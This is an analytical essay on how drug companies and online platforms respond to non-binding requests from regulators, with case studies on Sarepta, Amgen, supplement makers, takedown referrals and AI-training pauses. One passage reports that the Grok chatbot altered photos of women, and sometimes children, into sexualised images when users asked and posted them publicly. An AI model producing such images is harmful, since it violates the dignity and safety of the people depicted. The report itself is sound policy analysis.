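Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease that affects boys and young men. Its maker, Sarepta Therapeutics, had full approval to sell it for patients aged four and over who could still walk. For patients who could not walk, Sarepta had only accelerated approval, which a company can lose if a later trial fails to confirm that the drug works.

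In 2025, two teenage boys who could no longer walk died of liver failure after treatment with Elevidys, a gene therapy made by Sarepta. Sarepta stopped shipping Elevidys for patients who cannot walk on 15 June, according to BioSpace's *Lack of Transparency Tarnishes Sarepta’s Sheen as Patient Deaths Trigger FDA Battle*. On 3 July it told the FDA about a third death, of a 51-year-old man in a trial of a different Sarepta gene therapy that used the same type of virus to carry the gene.

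On Wednesday 16 July, the company told investors that it would lay off 500 people and add a stronger liver warning to Elevidys, but did not mention the third death. Its shares rose by as much as 40% that evening. A trade publication reported the death the next day, and the shares collapsed.

On Friday 18 July, Sarepta's managers learned from the news that the FDA might ask them to stop all shipments. According to Sarepta Therapeutics (2025), the request arrived shortly after 2:30 p.m. The company refused it in a public statement that evening, saying that its data showed no new safety problem in patients who could walk and that it would keep supplying them.

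The FDA publicized the refusal the same day, along with two measures that did not need Sarepta's consent. It halted the company's trials for limb-girdle muscular dystrophy, the disease the 51-year-old had, and revoked a "platform technology designation" for the virus that Elevidys also uses. It also told Sarepta that the approved use of Elevidys should cover only patients who could walk. FDA commissioner Marty Makary told Bloomberg News that the agency was considering revoking the drug's approval.

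On Monday evening, three days after refusing, Sarepta agreed to pause all US shipments from the close of business on Tuesday. An analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen expected the pause to last three to six months. On 28 July, ten days after making its request, the FDA recommended that Sarepta resume treating patients who could walk, and the company had restarted deliveries by 6 August. Shipments for other patients stayed on hold.

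### What changed Sarepta's mind

Sarepta's chief executive, Doug Ingram, said in Sarepta Therapeutics' announcement that "it became obvious that maintaining that productive working relationship required this temporary suspension". The company did not claim to have learned anything over the weekend about the drug's safety. A week later it said it had paused "at the suggestion of FDA" (Horak, 2025, *Elevidys shipments for ambulatory DMD patients to resume*). This is fairly good evidence that Sarepta paused because of pressure, although a company that might face lawsuits also has reason not to say that its product is dangerous.

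The FDA had several ways to hurt Sarepta. Most immediately, the company needed the agency to approve its new label, and Sarepta said the pause would give the two sides time to finish it. The talk of revoking approval was a weaker threat, because analysts at William Blair thought revoking a full approval "could take years".

Pressure from investors also mattered. By 22 July Sarepta's shares cost less than $13, down from $125 at the start of the year. The fall began before the FDA's request and continued after Sarepta agreed to it, so it cannot have been only a penalty for refusing. But investors were worried partly because of the FDA. The TD Cowen analyst wrote that continued defiance would have "irreparably damaged" the company's relationship with the agency. A regulator can therefore put indirect pressure on a company that depends on its approvals, through the company's shareholders.

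It is less clear whether the FDA halted the trials to punish the refusal. The agency cited the deaths as its reason, and it might have halted the trials even if Sarepta had agreed at once. The William Blair analysts found the timing "a bit peculiar" because the FDA had known about the third death for two weeks, and they suspected that the agency was responding to the public outcry.

Researchers seldom know what a firm would have done without pressure, but Sarepta announced its plans. On Friday evening it planned to keep supplying patients who could walk, and by Tuesday night it had stopped. The request changed nothing for patients who could not walk, because Sarepta had stopped supplying them a month earlier. The effect was therefore a pause of about a week for patients who could walk.

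The week-long pause probably prevented little harm. All three deaths that led to the request were of patients who could not walk, and the FDA concluded that a fourth, of an eight-year-old in Brazil, was unrelated to Elevidys. The pause could still have been worthwhile if the FDA's review had found a danger to patients who could walk. Fierce Pharma's *FDA takes U-turn on Sarepta's Elevidys* notes that the agency did not address the three earlier deaths when it reversed itself, and suggests that opposition from patients and their families played a part.

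The label change has lasted longer. The label now covers only patients who can walk, and Sarepta Therapeutics, in its second-quarter 2026 results, gave this as a reason for lower sales.

### When the request is to withdraw for good

Sarepta agreed to a pause, which it could hope would be short. Withdrawing a drug permanently costs a company more, and several companies have resisted requests to do so.

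| Drug and company | What the FDA wanted | What the company did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opana ER, an opioid painkiller (Endo) | Withdrawal, June 2017 | Agreed within a month | Endo took it off the market |
| Makena, to prevent premature birth (Covis) | Withdrawal, October 2020 | Contested it, then offered in March 2023 to wind down sales gradually | The FDA ordered withdrawal in April 2023 |
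| Pepaxto, for a blood cancer (Oncopeptides) | Withdrawal, 2021 | Agreed in October 2021, retracted in January 2022 | The FDA ordered withdrawal in February 2024 |
| Elevidys (Sarepta) | Pause, July 2025 | Refused, then agreed three days later | Shipments partly resumed |
| Tavneos, for a rare disease of the blood vessels (Amgen) | Withdrawal, January 2026 | Refused | Amgen was seeking a hearing in July 2026 |

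In the simplest case, the FDA asked Endo to stop selling Opana ER because people were injecting it, which had contributed to an outbreak of HIV. Endo complied without a hearing. With Makena, the FDA went straight to a formal proposal to withdraw approval after a large trial found no benefit, so Covis was resisting more than a request. The drug stayed on the market for another two and a half years.

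After a trial suggested that patients taking Pepaxto might die sooner, Oncopeptides agreed to withdraw the drug and stopped selling it in the United States. The company later changed its mind and tried to keep the drug's approval, but sales had already stopped. A researcher would therefore count this case as compliance if they looked only at sales, but as a refusal if they looked only at the approval.

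Amgen's refusal to withdraw Tavneos is the hardest case to reconcile with the idea that companies comply because they need the FDA for other things. The FDA asked for the withdrawal on 16 January 2026 and Amgen refused on 28 January, according to Fierce Pharma's *Amgen resists FDA request to pull rare disease drug Tavneos*. Amgen had 14 products with blockbuster sales in 2025 and needs the agency constantly. Its chief executive called Tavneos "a very small product" in its portfolio.

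In *CDER proposes to withdraw approval of TAVNEOS*, the FDA says that study staff who knew which patients had taken the drug manipulated the results of the main trial to make the drug look effective. The agency also reported fatal cases of liver injury. Amgen, which had bought the company that ran the trial, said that it knew of no problem with the underlying patient data. In April the FDA formally proposed withdrawing approval, and on 23 July Amgen (2026) submitted data to support its request for a hearing.

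Money partly explains Amgen's refusal. Tavneos brought in $459 million in 2025, 62% more than the year before. At the 2025 rate, Amgen would sell roughly another $690 million of the drug during an 18-month formal withdrawal process, even if it lost. The threat of that process puts little pressure on Amgen to comply, because losing would mean little more than the withdrawal the FDA had already requested. Amgen may also have judged that the officials who review its other drugs would not hold the refusal against it. Several of Parrillo's interviewees thought drug companies exaggerate that risk. Sarepta, by contrast, needed an FDA decision about the disputed product itself.

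These five cases don't show how often companies refuse. AP gives no figures for "almost always", and there seems to be no public count of the FDA's requests or of companies' refusals. A company that agrees in private can announce the withdrawal as its own decision, and outsiders won't know that the FDA asked. Refusals become news, so the fact that four of the five companies in the table resisted at some point doesn't show that most companies do. A researcher could start a count with the FDA's list of withdrawn accelerated approvals and request the correspondence about each one.

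### Warning letters to supplement makers

The FDA regulates supplements as food, so companies can sell them without first proving they are safe or effective. When the agency finds an illegal drug in a supplement, it usually sends a warning letter asking the company to correct the violation and report back within 15 days. The letters often add that the FDA could take enforcement action "without further notice" if the company doesn't stop distribution immediately. These requests ought to be more persuasive because they ask companies to stop breaking the law.

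Pieter Cohen and co-authors checked what happened to 31 products after the FDA sent letters about them to 18 companies. Each product contained one of three stimulants that the agency considers illegal in supplements. Carome (2022) reports the results in *Outrage of the Month*, a column for the campaign group Public Citizen. The results differ greatly depending on what one counts.

| Result after the warning letter | Products | Share of the 31 |
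|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer recalled it | 1 | 3% |
| No longer on sale online | 22 | 71% |
| Still on sale, on average six years later | 9 | 29% |
| Still on sale and containing at least one illegal stimulant | 5 | 16% |
| Still on sale and containing the stimulant named in the letter | 2 | 6% |

Carome concludes that the FDA too often fails to follow up. The nine products support this, especially the four whose labels listed an illegal ingredient, because an official could have checked those labels in a few minutes.

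The 3% recall figure is a poor measure of compliance, because a company could obey the letter by ending sales without recalling what it had already sold. The 71% figure is also a poor measure of success, because some of the 22 supplements would have disappeared within six years anyway, and companies may have sold the same powder under a new name. The study had no comparison group of similar products whose makers received no letter, so it cannot show how many withdrawals the letters caused.

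Five of the nine remaining products contained an illegal stimulant, but in three of the five it was not the one the FDA had named. Some companies may have replaced the ingredient named in the letter with another, much as the Ecuadorian firms corrected their reported revenue and then reported higher costs.

Tucker, Fischer and colleagues (2018), in *Unapproved Pharmaceutical Ingredients Included in Dietary Supplements*, used a larger set of FDA records, with 776 findings of hidden or illegal drugs in supplements between 2007 and 2016. Companies voluntarily recalled the product in 360 cases, or 46%. This share is hard to compare with the 1 in 31 from Cohen's team, who started with products that had received a letter and looked for recalls afterwards. Tucker and colleagues used a database that lists voluntary recalls alongside the FDA's own notices, so a recall was one of the ways a product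 got into their sample.

Counting products is also misleading, because two recalls in 2009 accounted for 99 of the 360 products recalled, more than a quarter. On the other hand, the FDA often could not have asked for a recall because it did not know which company to ask. Its records named a company in only 415 of the 776 cases. The problem grew as the agency began to sample websites and international mail. From 2012 to 2016 it named no company in 69% of cases, and by 2015 it was dealing with more than 80% of products through public notices.

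Laboratory tests found illegal ingredients in 28 products more than once, at least six months apart, and 19 of these had new ones the second or third time. The 28 are only 4% of the distinct products, but the FDA tests only a fraction of what is on sale, so the true share was probably higher.

According to SupplySide Supplement Journal's *Research*, a lawyer for the Council for Responsible Nutrition, a supplement industry trade association, said that "bad actors" do not see warning letters alone as a sufficient threat. Established companies have an interest in saying so, since they lose sales to competitors that add stimulants. But the argument is sound, because a company with no approval to lose and no other business with the FDA has little reason to care about the agency's goodwill. It will mainly consider whether the agency is likely to act.

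### Notices about missing trial results

Many companies and universities must post the results of clinical trials on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, within a year of finishing, but many don't. CenterWatch reports a study of 3,951 industry trials in which only 43.2% fully complied with the law.

The FDA's usual first step over a particular trial is a "pre-notice", a letter that describes the possible violation and asks the recipient to fix it within 30 days. If the results are still missing, the agency can publish a formal notice of noncompliance, as JD Supra explains, and fines can follow. Reshma Ramachandran and colleagues obtained 58 pre-notices that the FDA had sent between 2013 and April 2021, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. That is about seven a year, when thousands of trials were out of compliance. The FDA has since sent them more often, and by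 April 2026 the totals had reached 232 pre-notices and eight formal notices, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*.

The 224 of 232 recipients (97%) who got no formal notice did not necessarily all comply, because the FDA may not have sent one to everyone who ignored a pre-notice. The campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines suspected that it had not. Its petition, as summarized in the FDA's reply (FDA 2024), asked the agency to be "more stringent" with sponsors who fail to react and to send at least 250 pre-notices a year. Some recipients of recent letters may also still have been within their 30 days.

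Even if the 97% figure were correct, it would overstate the letters' effect, because many sponsors post results late without any letter. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* covers trials of drugs already on the market, including 300 that had ended by July 2018. Sponsors had posted results for 204 of these, and half of those postings came more than 16 months after the trial's main completion date. The 43.2% figure measures full compliance with the law, so it is not a usable baseline for sponsors that answer a pre-notice, which are already late by then.

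On 30 March 2026 the FDA sent messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials, asking for "voluntary compliance". The agency could have measured the effect of a message by sending a randomly chosen half in March and the rest in September, then comparing how many results each group posted over the summer. Every sponsor would still have received a message. A simple count of results posted after the messages will be harder to interpret, because some recipients had already submitted results and only needed to finish a quality review.

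### Antibiotics on farms

In December 2013 the FDA asked drug companies to stop selling medically important antibiotics for making farm animals grow faster. Bacteria that survive these drugs on farms can infect people. The agency wanted companies to remove that use from their labels within three years, and to put the remaining uses in feed and water under the supervision of vets. It used guidance because it would otherwise have had to withdraw approvals drug by drug, with a possible hearing each time.

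All 26 companies agreed within months, and by January 2017 they had changed or withdrawn every affected product. American law forbids farmers to put a drug in feed for a use that is not on its label, so once the companies had voluntarily removed growth promotion from the labels, farmers could no longer legally use the drugs for it. The FDA therefore needed cooperation from 26 companies rather than many thousands of farmers.

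The FDA's annual reports give sales of these antibiotics by weight.

| Year | Sales of medically important antibiotics for farm animals (million kg) |
|---|---|
| 2013 | 9.2 |
| 2015 | 9.7 |
| 2016 | 8.4 |
| 2017 | 5.6 |
| 2018 | 6.0 |

Sales rose for two years after every company had agreed, so a researcher who checked in 2015 would have called the request a failure. Sales then fell by 43% between 2015 and 2017. Sales of antibiotics the guidance did not cover fell only slightly in 2017, so a general decline in demand cannot explain most of the drop. Farmers also do not seem to have switched to those drugs in large amounts.

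But the request was not the only cause of the drop in sales. In 2015 the FDA issued a binding rule on how vets authorize drugs in feed, and big buyers of chicken were demanding birds raised without antibiotics. Farmers may also have stocked up before the deadline, which would make 2017 sales lower than actual use and could explain part of the rise in 2018.

The companies gave up less than their agreement suggests, because they could still sell many of the same drugs to prevent disease, sometimes at similar doses. With a vet's approval, a farmer who had used one of these antibiotics to promote growth could still give it to healthy animals for prevention. Farmers bought less by weight, but the sales figures don't show how much of the remaining use was growth promotion labeled as disease prevention.

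### Studies that companies owe

The FDA often approves a drug before all the evidence is available and relies on the company to study it further. It can require some of these studies, including certain safety studies and trials to confirm an accelerated approval. For others, it accepts the company's promise to do them. If legal force mattered most, companies would finish the required studies on time.

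Hilzenrath (2026), in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, found from government records that many of the studies the FDA had ordered were behind schedule or overdue. The agency can threaten to withdraw a drug, but patients may be relying on it by then, and companies know that the FDA is reluctant to take it away from patients. Some companies also have reason to delay because the results can count against their drug, as happened to Makena and Pepaxto in trials meant to confirm that they worked.

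Companies and researchers also run many studies that nobody required. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* covers about 600 trials of drugs that the FDA had approved without requiring further clinical studies or obtaining a commitment to run them. By July 2018, 218 of the trials (36%) were complete, 82 had stopped early, and most of the rest were still under way. Of the 300 that had ended, 73% were completed.

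Neither figure can be compared with the lateness of required studies, because voluntary trials have no official deadline and companies will mostly choose trials they expect to help sell the drug. A fair comparison would match required and promised studies of similar size and purpose, agreed in the same years, and follow both for the same length of time.

### Approval, checking and cost

How companies responded to these requests depended in large part on how much they relied on the FDA's approval, how easily the agency could check what they did, and how much complying cost.

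| Request | Dependence on approval | Ease of checking | Cost of complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change antibiotic labels | High | Easy, because labels are public | Fairly low, because other uses remained |
| Post trial results | High for drug companies, lower for universities | Easy, because the website is public | Usually low, unless the results are embarrassing |
| Pause Elevidys | Very high, with a label change pending | Easy | High but temporary |
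| Withdraw Tavneos | High | Easy | High and permanent |
| Stop selling an adulterated supplement | None | Hard, because labels can omit the drug | High if customers buy it for the stimulant |

Antibiotic makers and supplement sellers differ sharply on all three factors, so comparing them cannot show which factor matters most. The two requests about prescription drugs are more informative. Sarepta and Amgen both depended on the FDA, and neither could have hidden its shipments, but Amgen faced a permanent loss and had no comparable decision pending on the same drug. Amgen refused and did not back down. Companies that depend on a regulator seem more likely to agree to a short pause than to a permanent withdrawal, although two companies are thin evidence for that.

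Compliance that is easy to check improves only if someone checks it. Anyone can look up a missing trial result, yet for years the FDA sent only about seven pre-notices annually. Similarly, four of the supplements still on sale listed an illegal ingredient on the label.

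## Requests to online platforms

Governments ask online platforms to remove specific posts, change their rules on what can be posted, and hold back whole products. Police units and regulators often report that platforms remove 80% or 90% of the posts they flag. But most of those posts already broke the platform's rules, so removing them was a small concession, and platforms might have done it anyway. Changing a rule or pausing a product is a larger concession, and platforms have refused or delayed more of those requests.

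### Requests to remove posts

Europol, the European Union's police agency, has run an Internet Referral Unit since July 2015. Its staff look for terrorist propaganda and send the links to the companies that host it. According to Europol's *2023 EU Internet Referral Unit Transparency Report* (2025), these referrals "are not enforceable acts", and each company decides whether to remove the material under its own terms of service. A cyber unit in Israel's State Attorney's Office makes similar requests. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, alerts platforms to posts that the public has complained about. The Election Integrity Partnership, a group of American researchers rather than a government body, reported misleading posts during the 2020 election.

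| Who asked | When | Number | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europol | First year | Over 11,000 items | 91% |
| Europol | 2015 to early 2019 | 96,166 items | 84% |
| Europol, audio propaganda only | March 2026 | 17,298 links | 77% so far |
| Israel's cyber unit | 2016 | 2,241 requests | 69% in full, 7% in part |
| Israel's cyber unit | 2017 | 12,351 requests | 85% in full, 3% in part |
| Israel's cyber unit | 2019 | 19,606 requests | 90% |
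| Israel's cyber unit | Conflict of 2021 | 1,241 requests | About 70% |
| eSafety, abuse of adults | 2024–25 | 218 alerts | 79% |
| Election Integrity Partnership | 2020 | 4,832 links | 13%, with another 22% labelled or hidden behind a warning |

Europol published the first-year figure, and *German police launches National Internet Referral Unit* (2019) gives the total up to early 2019. The 77% figure comes from Luxembourg police's *Europol coordinates largest referral action targeting terrorist audio propaganda* (2026). That figure is weak evidence of a decline, because Europol announced it within weeks of sending the links and because platforms find audio harder to moderate than pictures or video.

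The Israeli figures for 2016 and 2017 appear in *Social media giants continue to collaborate with Israel's illegal 'Cyber Unit'*, by Adalah, a legal centre for Israel's Arab minority that challenged the unit in court. Calcalist's *Who gets to define incitement?* covers 2019 and the 2021 conflict, when compliance ranged from 45% at Instagram to 91% at TikTok. The Intercept's *Israel Asked Facebook to Censor Iran War Content, Internal Documents Show* (2026) puts compliance at 92% in 2023 and, citing another outlet, 94% since October 2023. Israel's rates are not directly comparable with Europol's because one Israeli request can list hundreds of posts.

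### Why the rates are so high

The Israeli unit mostly makes requests that it can expect platforms to grant. Israel's Supreme Court described the unit's procedure in its April 2021 judgment on Adalah's challenge, *Adalah v. State Attorney's Office* (2022). Before the unit contacts a platform, the post must appear to break Israeli law and must also violate the platform's terms of use. The unit then weighs removal against freedom of expression. According to Europol's *2021 EU Internet Referral Unit Transparency Report* (2022), its staff also check each item against the platform's terms before they refer it.

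A high removal rate therefore shows mainly that officials know the platforms' rules and that platforms apply them. Rates are much lower when people report posts less selectively or when the rules are less clear. FuJo, a research institute in Dublin, found that platforms acted on only half of a set of items reported during Irish elections, though they removed or geographically blocked all the illegal content in it. An FBI agent testified in the American lawsuit *Missouri v. Biden* that platforms took down about half of the election posts the bureau flagged.

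Platforms acted even less often on reports from the Election Integrity Partnership. According to the *EIP Final Report*, the four main platforms replied to between 76% and 90% of the reports addressed to them, but a reply meant only that they were looking into the matter. On 7 December 2020, the researchers ran a program that visited every link they had collected. Platforms had acted on 35% of the links, mostly by adding a label. They appeared to have removed 13%, but that figure may be too high because the program could not tell whether the platform or the author had deleted a missing post.

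The 35% doesn't measure how often platforms complied with government requests either. Only 16% of the reports came through the Center for Internet Security, a non-profit that mostly passed on complaints from election officials. The researchers wrote most of the others.

None of these rates is adjusted for posts that the platform would have removed anyway because of its own filters or users' complaints. A report may still get those posts removed days or weeks sooner, which could matter a lot for a fast-spreading video of an attack.

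There is some evidence on what platforms catch by themselves. In September 2023, Europol and several national police forces flagged 2,145 items to TikTok. Europol noted in its announcement that TikTok reported removing 95% of violent extremist content proactively. That is probably a share of what TikTok removed, so it leaves out whatever TikTok never found. TikTok might have found fewer than 95% of the flagged items on its own, since they had escaped its filters at least until then.

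A referral unit could measure its effect by reporting a random half of the posts it finds a week late and counting how many of those disappear before it reports them. Officials would reasonably refuse to delay reports of terrorist instructions, but they could try this with old propaganda that few people are watching.

Removing more posts also doesn't necessarily reduce harm, because a platform can achieve a high compliance rate by deleting lawful posts that police have reported. After the European Commission announced in 2017 that platforms had removed 90% of the content Europol referred to them, a written question in the European Parliament, *EU Internet Forum and content removal*, asked what share of that referred content was illegal. Statewatch (2017), a civil liberties group, argued that the criteria for removal matter more than the quantity.

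The Intercept's documents give some reason for concern about this. In some requests about the war with Iran, Israeli officials cited Meta's rules without claiming that the posts broke Israeli law, and reused wording from earlier requests about the war in Gaza. Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, took this as a sign that "they don't expect their requests are being reviewed very carefully". Meta replied that it assesses every report against its policies, whoever sends it. The variation between platforms in 2021 suggests that at least some were making their own judgements then, although the unit may have sent them different material.

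### Did the threat of a law help?

In September 2016 Israel's justice minister, Ayelet Shaked, said that platforms were complying with up to 95% of requests, compared with 50% a year earlier. Fortune's *Why Facebook and Google Are Complying With Israel to Delete Certain Content* (2016) suggested that her threat to legislate might have led them to comply more often. The unit's figures for the whole of 2016 show that platforms complied with 69% of requests, or 77% counting partial removals, so "up to 95%" may describe the most cooperative platform or the month with the highest compliance.

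If the threat was the main reason for compliance, the rate should have fallen once the threat weakened. The Supreme Court's judgment mentions two bills, from 2016 and 2018, that would have let courts order more kinds of content off the internet. Neither passed, yet compliance was 90% in 2019. Platforms may still have feared a later bill, but the unit had also had four years to learn which reports succeed. According to Lawfare, some platforms had also made it a "trusted flagger", so they handled its reports first and perhaps with less scrutiny. The threat may have helped start a routine that then continued without it.

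Figures from Australia allow a rough comparison between requests that a regulator could follow with an order and requests that it could not. The online safety regulator, eSafety, can order a platform to remove abuse of an adult only if the abuser intended serious harm, which few complaints can show. In 2024–25 it sent 218 alerts that had no statutory force, and platforms removed the material in 79% of cases (eSafety, 2025). It also sent 44 statutory notifications about posts that met the legal threshold. These did not compel removal, but eSafety could have followed them with an order, and platforms removed the material in 66% of cases. With only 44 notifications, the difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign here that the possibility of an order raised compliance.

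eSafety has stronger powers over intimate images posted without consent. It reported success in 96.2% of completed cases, and issued no formal notices that year. In July 2026 it put the rate at 98%. The 96.2% figure counts some outcomes other than removal as success, including a referral to the police. Large platforms also ban such images outright, so their own rules may explain the high rate as much as eSafety's powers do. eSafety had the most trouble with foreign pornography and "leak" sites, many of which hide their location and give no contact address.

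A platform can also mistake a request for an order. One alert released by eSafety (2025) asked the platform to review a post against its own standards and take whatever action, "if any", it considered appropriate. But in February 2025 a tribunal treated an alert that eSafety had sent to X as a formal removal notice. eSafety then changed its template to make clear that the message was not a legal notice. It also stopped calling the alerts "informal requests" because they "do not direct platforms to act" (*Information about adult cyber-abuse (ACA) complaints and complaint notifications*, 2026). Platform staff may therefore have complied with some earlier alerts because they thought they had to.

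eSafety has since largely given up the non-statutory alerts for abuse of adults. Counts released by eSafety (2026) show that it sent 601 in 2022–23 but only 5 in the second half of 2025. It sent 57 statutory notifications in those six months, more than in the whole of the previous year.

Since June 2022, EU member states have been able to order companies to take down terrorist content within an hour, but their authorities still make non-binding requests far more often. In 2023, national authorities sent 329 such orders and 35,164 requests, known as referrals, through Europol's system.

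### Requests to change the rules

Meta grants most of Israel's requests about individual posts, but it has so far declined to adopt a rule that Israel wanted. According to a source who spoke to The Intercept, Israel asked Meta to restrict all images of war damage on Israeli territory, just as Israeli military censorship restricts the country's press. The rule would have covered billions of users and Meta would have had to defend it in public, whereas removing a post under an existing rule affects one user and usually attracts no attention.

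The European Commission had more success with its code of conduct on hate speech, which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube signed in May 2016. The companies promised to prohibit incitement to hatred in their rules and to review most reports of illegal hate speech within 24 hours. The Commission then organised regular tests, in which civil society groups reported posts for several weeks and recorded how the companies responded.

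| Results published | Reports reviewed within 24 hours | Reported content removed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 40% | 28% |
| June 2017 | 51% | 59% |
| January 2018 | 82% | 70% |
| February 2019 | 89% | 72% |
| June 2020 | 90% | 71% |
| October 2021 | 81% | 63% |
| November 2022 | 64% | 64% |

The companies improved a great deal in the first year or so, but they also faced the threat of legislation. After the first round, the Commission warned that they would have to move quickly to show that a law was unnecessary. Germany was meanwhile preparing a law, passed in June 2017, with fines of up to €50 million for platforms that failed to deal with illegal posts. The groups doing the reporting may also have become better at choosing posts that clearly broke the law. Without a comparison group of platforms that had not signed, the table cannot show how much of the rise the code caused.

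The later decline is harder to explain. Part of it may come from the companies that joined after 2016, since adding platforms can change the average. Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter can't have caused the decline, because the last round of tests took place in spring 2022 and he took over that October.

The decline also began around the time that a binding law became likely. The Commission proposed the Digital Services Act in December 2020, and it became law in 2022. The threat of a law works only if refusing a request makes the law more likely. By 2021 platforms could expect the new law however well they did in the next test, so they had less to gain from a good result. This could explain why their behaviour got worse as the law approached, when a simple theory of threats would predict improvement. A shortage of moderators during the pandemic would also fit the timing. In January 2025 the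 Commission brought a revised code under the Digital Services Act, so following it is no longer purely voluntary.

### American pressure over COVID-19

*Missouri v. Biden*, a lawsuit by two states and several individuals, made public many emails between American officials and platforms. They show White House staff pressing Facebook for months in 2021 to do more about posts that discouraged vaccination, including posts that broke none of its rules. On 16 July President Biden said platforms were "killing people". A week later Facebook wrote to the surgeon general about steps it had just taken to change what it removed and to act against the "disinformation dozen", 12 people whom a campaign group blamed for much of the anti-vaccine material online. In August it announced that it had removed about three dozen pages, groups and accounts linked to them.

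The sequence suggests that the pressure had some effect, at least on timing. But Facebook had announced in December 2020, before Biden took office, that it would remove false claims about the vaccines. It also refused some of the White House's demands, which is partly why officials became so angry in their emails. And it had its own reasons to act, since advertisers and many users disliked the material.

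An internal Facebook exchange about the origin of the virus is more direct evidence. From February to May 2021, Facebook removed claims that the virus was man-made. When a senior executive later asked why, a colleague replied that the company had been under pressure from "the administration and others" to do more. The colleague knew about the decision and was not writing for the public. But "others" could include journalists, health bodies and Facebook's own staff, and the policy began less than three weeks after Biden's inauguration. Facebook dropped it in May, when scientists and the government were taking the possibility of a laboratory leak more seriously.

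In August 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the chairman of the House Judiciary Committee in a letter that senior officials had "repeatedly pressured" the company to censor COVID-19 content, including humour and satire. He called the pressure wrong and regretted that Meta had not objected more openly. He also wrote that "it was our decision whether or not to take content down", and that the company had changed its enforcement "in the wake of" the pressure.

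Zuckerberg's letter is good evidence that the pressure happened, which the emails had already shown, but weaker evidence that it caused the company's decisions. The letter's phrase "in the wake of" describes only the order of events. Zuckerberg also had reason to blame a Democratic administration for unpopular decisions, since he was writing ten weeks before an election to a Republican chairman who had been investigating his company. The television executives of the 1970s had the opposite incentive when they denied that officials had pushed them into the family hour.

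The lawsuit did not settle the question, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue. A researcher would need Facebook's draft policies from before each meeting with officials, to compare with the policies it adopted afterwards. The comparison could still miss changes Facebook made in advance because it expected a complaint.

### Apps and groups about immigration agents

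In 2025 the Trump administration asked platforms to remove tools people used to report sightings of immigration agents. On 2 October Apple took down ICEBlock, an app with more than a million users by its developer's count. Attorney General Pam Bondi said the Justice Department had demanded the removal that day. Apple cited information from law enforcement about risks to officers. Later that month Meta removed a Chicago Facebook group with nearly 80,000 members after the Justice Department contacted the company. Meta said the group had broken its policy against coordinating harm.

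The request very likely caused Apple to act when it did. ICEBlock had been in Apple's store since the spring, and officials had complained publicly about it since the summer, but Apple removed it within hours of the request. However, a gunman had attacked an immigration office in Dallas the week before, and officials said he had looked for apps of this kind. Apple might have reconsidered the app after the shooting anyway. Google removed a similar app around the same time and said the Justice Department had not contacted it. Google could have been reacting to the shooting or to what had just happened to Apple.

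Neither company lost much money by complying. Apple had more to lose by refusing, because the same department was already suing it over an alleged smartphone monopoly and the administration could decide which of its imports to tax. Officials did not need to mention the lawsuit or the import taxes to put pressure on Apple. The department had no general power to order Apple to remove a lawful app from its store, so its strongest means of pressure was unrelated to immigration.

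### Requests to pause a product

In June 2024 Meta was about to start training AI models on public Facebook and Instagram posts by adults in Europe. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, Meta's main privacy regulator in the EU, asked it to wait. On 14 June, 12 days before the planned start, Meta agreed. It called the delay a setback for European innovation and also held back its AI assistant in Europe.

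Meta had announced that it would start training on 26 June, and without the request it would probably have done so, unless another authority had stopped it first. Campaigners had already complained to regulators in 11 countries and asked for urgent action. During the 11-month pause, Europe's data regulators published a joint opinion on AI training, and Meta revised its notices to users and its objection form. Meta began training on 27 May 2025, days after a German court refused to block it. The request therefore delayed the training and led to some changes in the process, but did not keep the posts out of Meta's models.

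X responded differently to the same regulator. Since May 2024, it had been using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, a chatbot made by its sister company xAI. In August, the Irish commission told the High Court that X had refused to stop. Two days after the case began, X agreed to suspend its use of posts collected between 7 May and 1 August, and in September it made that undertaking permanent.

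Both companies faced the same law and the same possible fines, so the penalties cannot explain why they responded differently. Meta only had to delay something it had not started, while X had to stop something that was already feeding into its next model. Meta also had more experience of the commission's penalties, including a fine of €1.2 billion in 2023. X may have doubted that the commission would go to court, since the commission had never used that power before. If so, X had a low estimate of *p* in the earlier inequality and raised it once the case began.

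In February 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek accepted a request from South Korea's privacy regulator to suspend new downloads of its app. People who already had the app could keep using it, and anyone could still use the website, so the pause slowed the service's growth but did not interrupt the service. Downloads resumed in late April, after DeepSeek had changed its privacy policy. A few weeks before the Korean request, DeepSeek had told Italy's regulator that European law did not apply to it, and the regulator had ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek therefore already knew, when South Korea made its request, that refusing a regulator could lead to an order.

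### Sexualised images made by Grok

In early January 2026, X users were asking Grok to alter photographs of women, and in some cases children, to show them in little or no clothing. Grok often did so and posted the results publicly. Several governments contacted X within days.

| Date in January 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5 | Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, asks X to explain how it is protecting users |
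| 9 | X limits Grok's image tool on the platform to paying subscribers |
| 10 and 11 | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok |
| 12 | Ofcom opens a formal investigation, which could lead to a large fine |
| 14 | X says that Grok will no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing, for any user |

X's first response fell well short of a pause, because paying customers and people who used Grok outside X could still make the images. The broader restriction came only after two countries had blocked the service and a third had begun formal proceedings. This order suggests that the stronger measures mattered, but public anger also grew over those ten days, and advertisers and app stores may have pressed X in private. The timing alone doesn't show how much each of these mattered.

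Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, sought information from both X and xAI (eSafety, 2026). It could back a request to remove a particular intimate image of an adult with a binding order. But its enforceable codes on unlawful material covered the generation of child sexual abuse material, not of sexualised images of adults, so it could not use them to make the companies stop the tool from generating the latter. Removing images one by one does little good while the tool can produce another in seconds.

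### Cost and backstop

| Request | Cost to the platform | Backstop | Usual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a post that breaks the platform's rules | Very low | Varies, and often unnecessary | Removal in roughly 70% to 95% of cases |
| Remove or label a post that may break no rule | Low for one post, higher as a habit | Usually none | Action in roughly a third to a half of cases |
| Change a rule | Moderate, because it affects every user and attracts criticism | A new law, or trouble with the government over something else | Mixed, and hard to attribute to the request |
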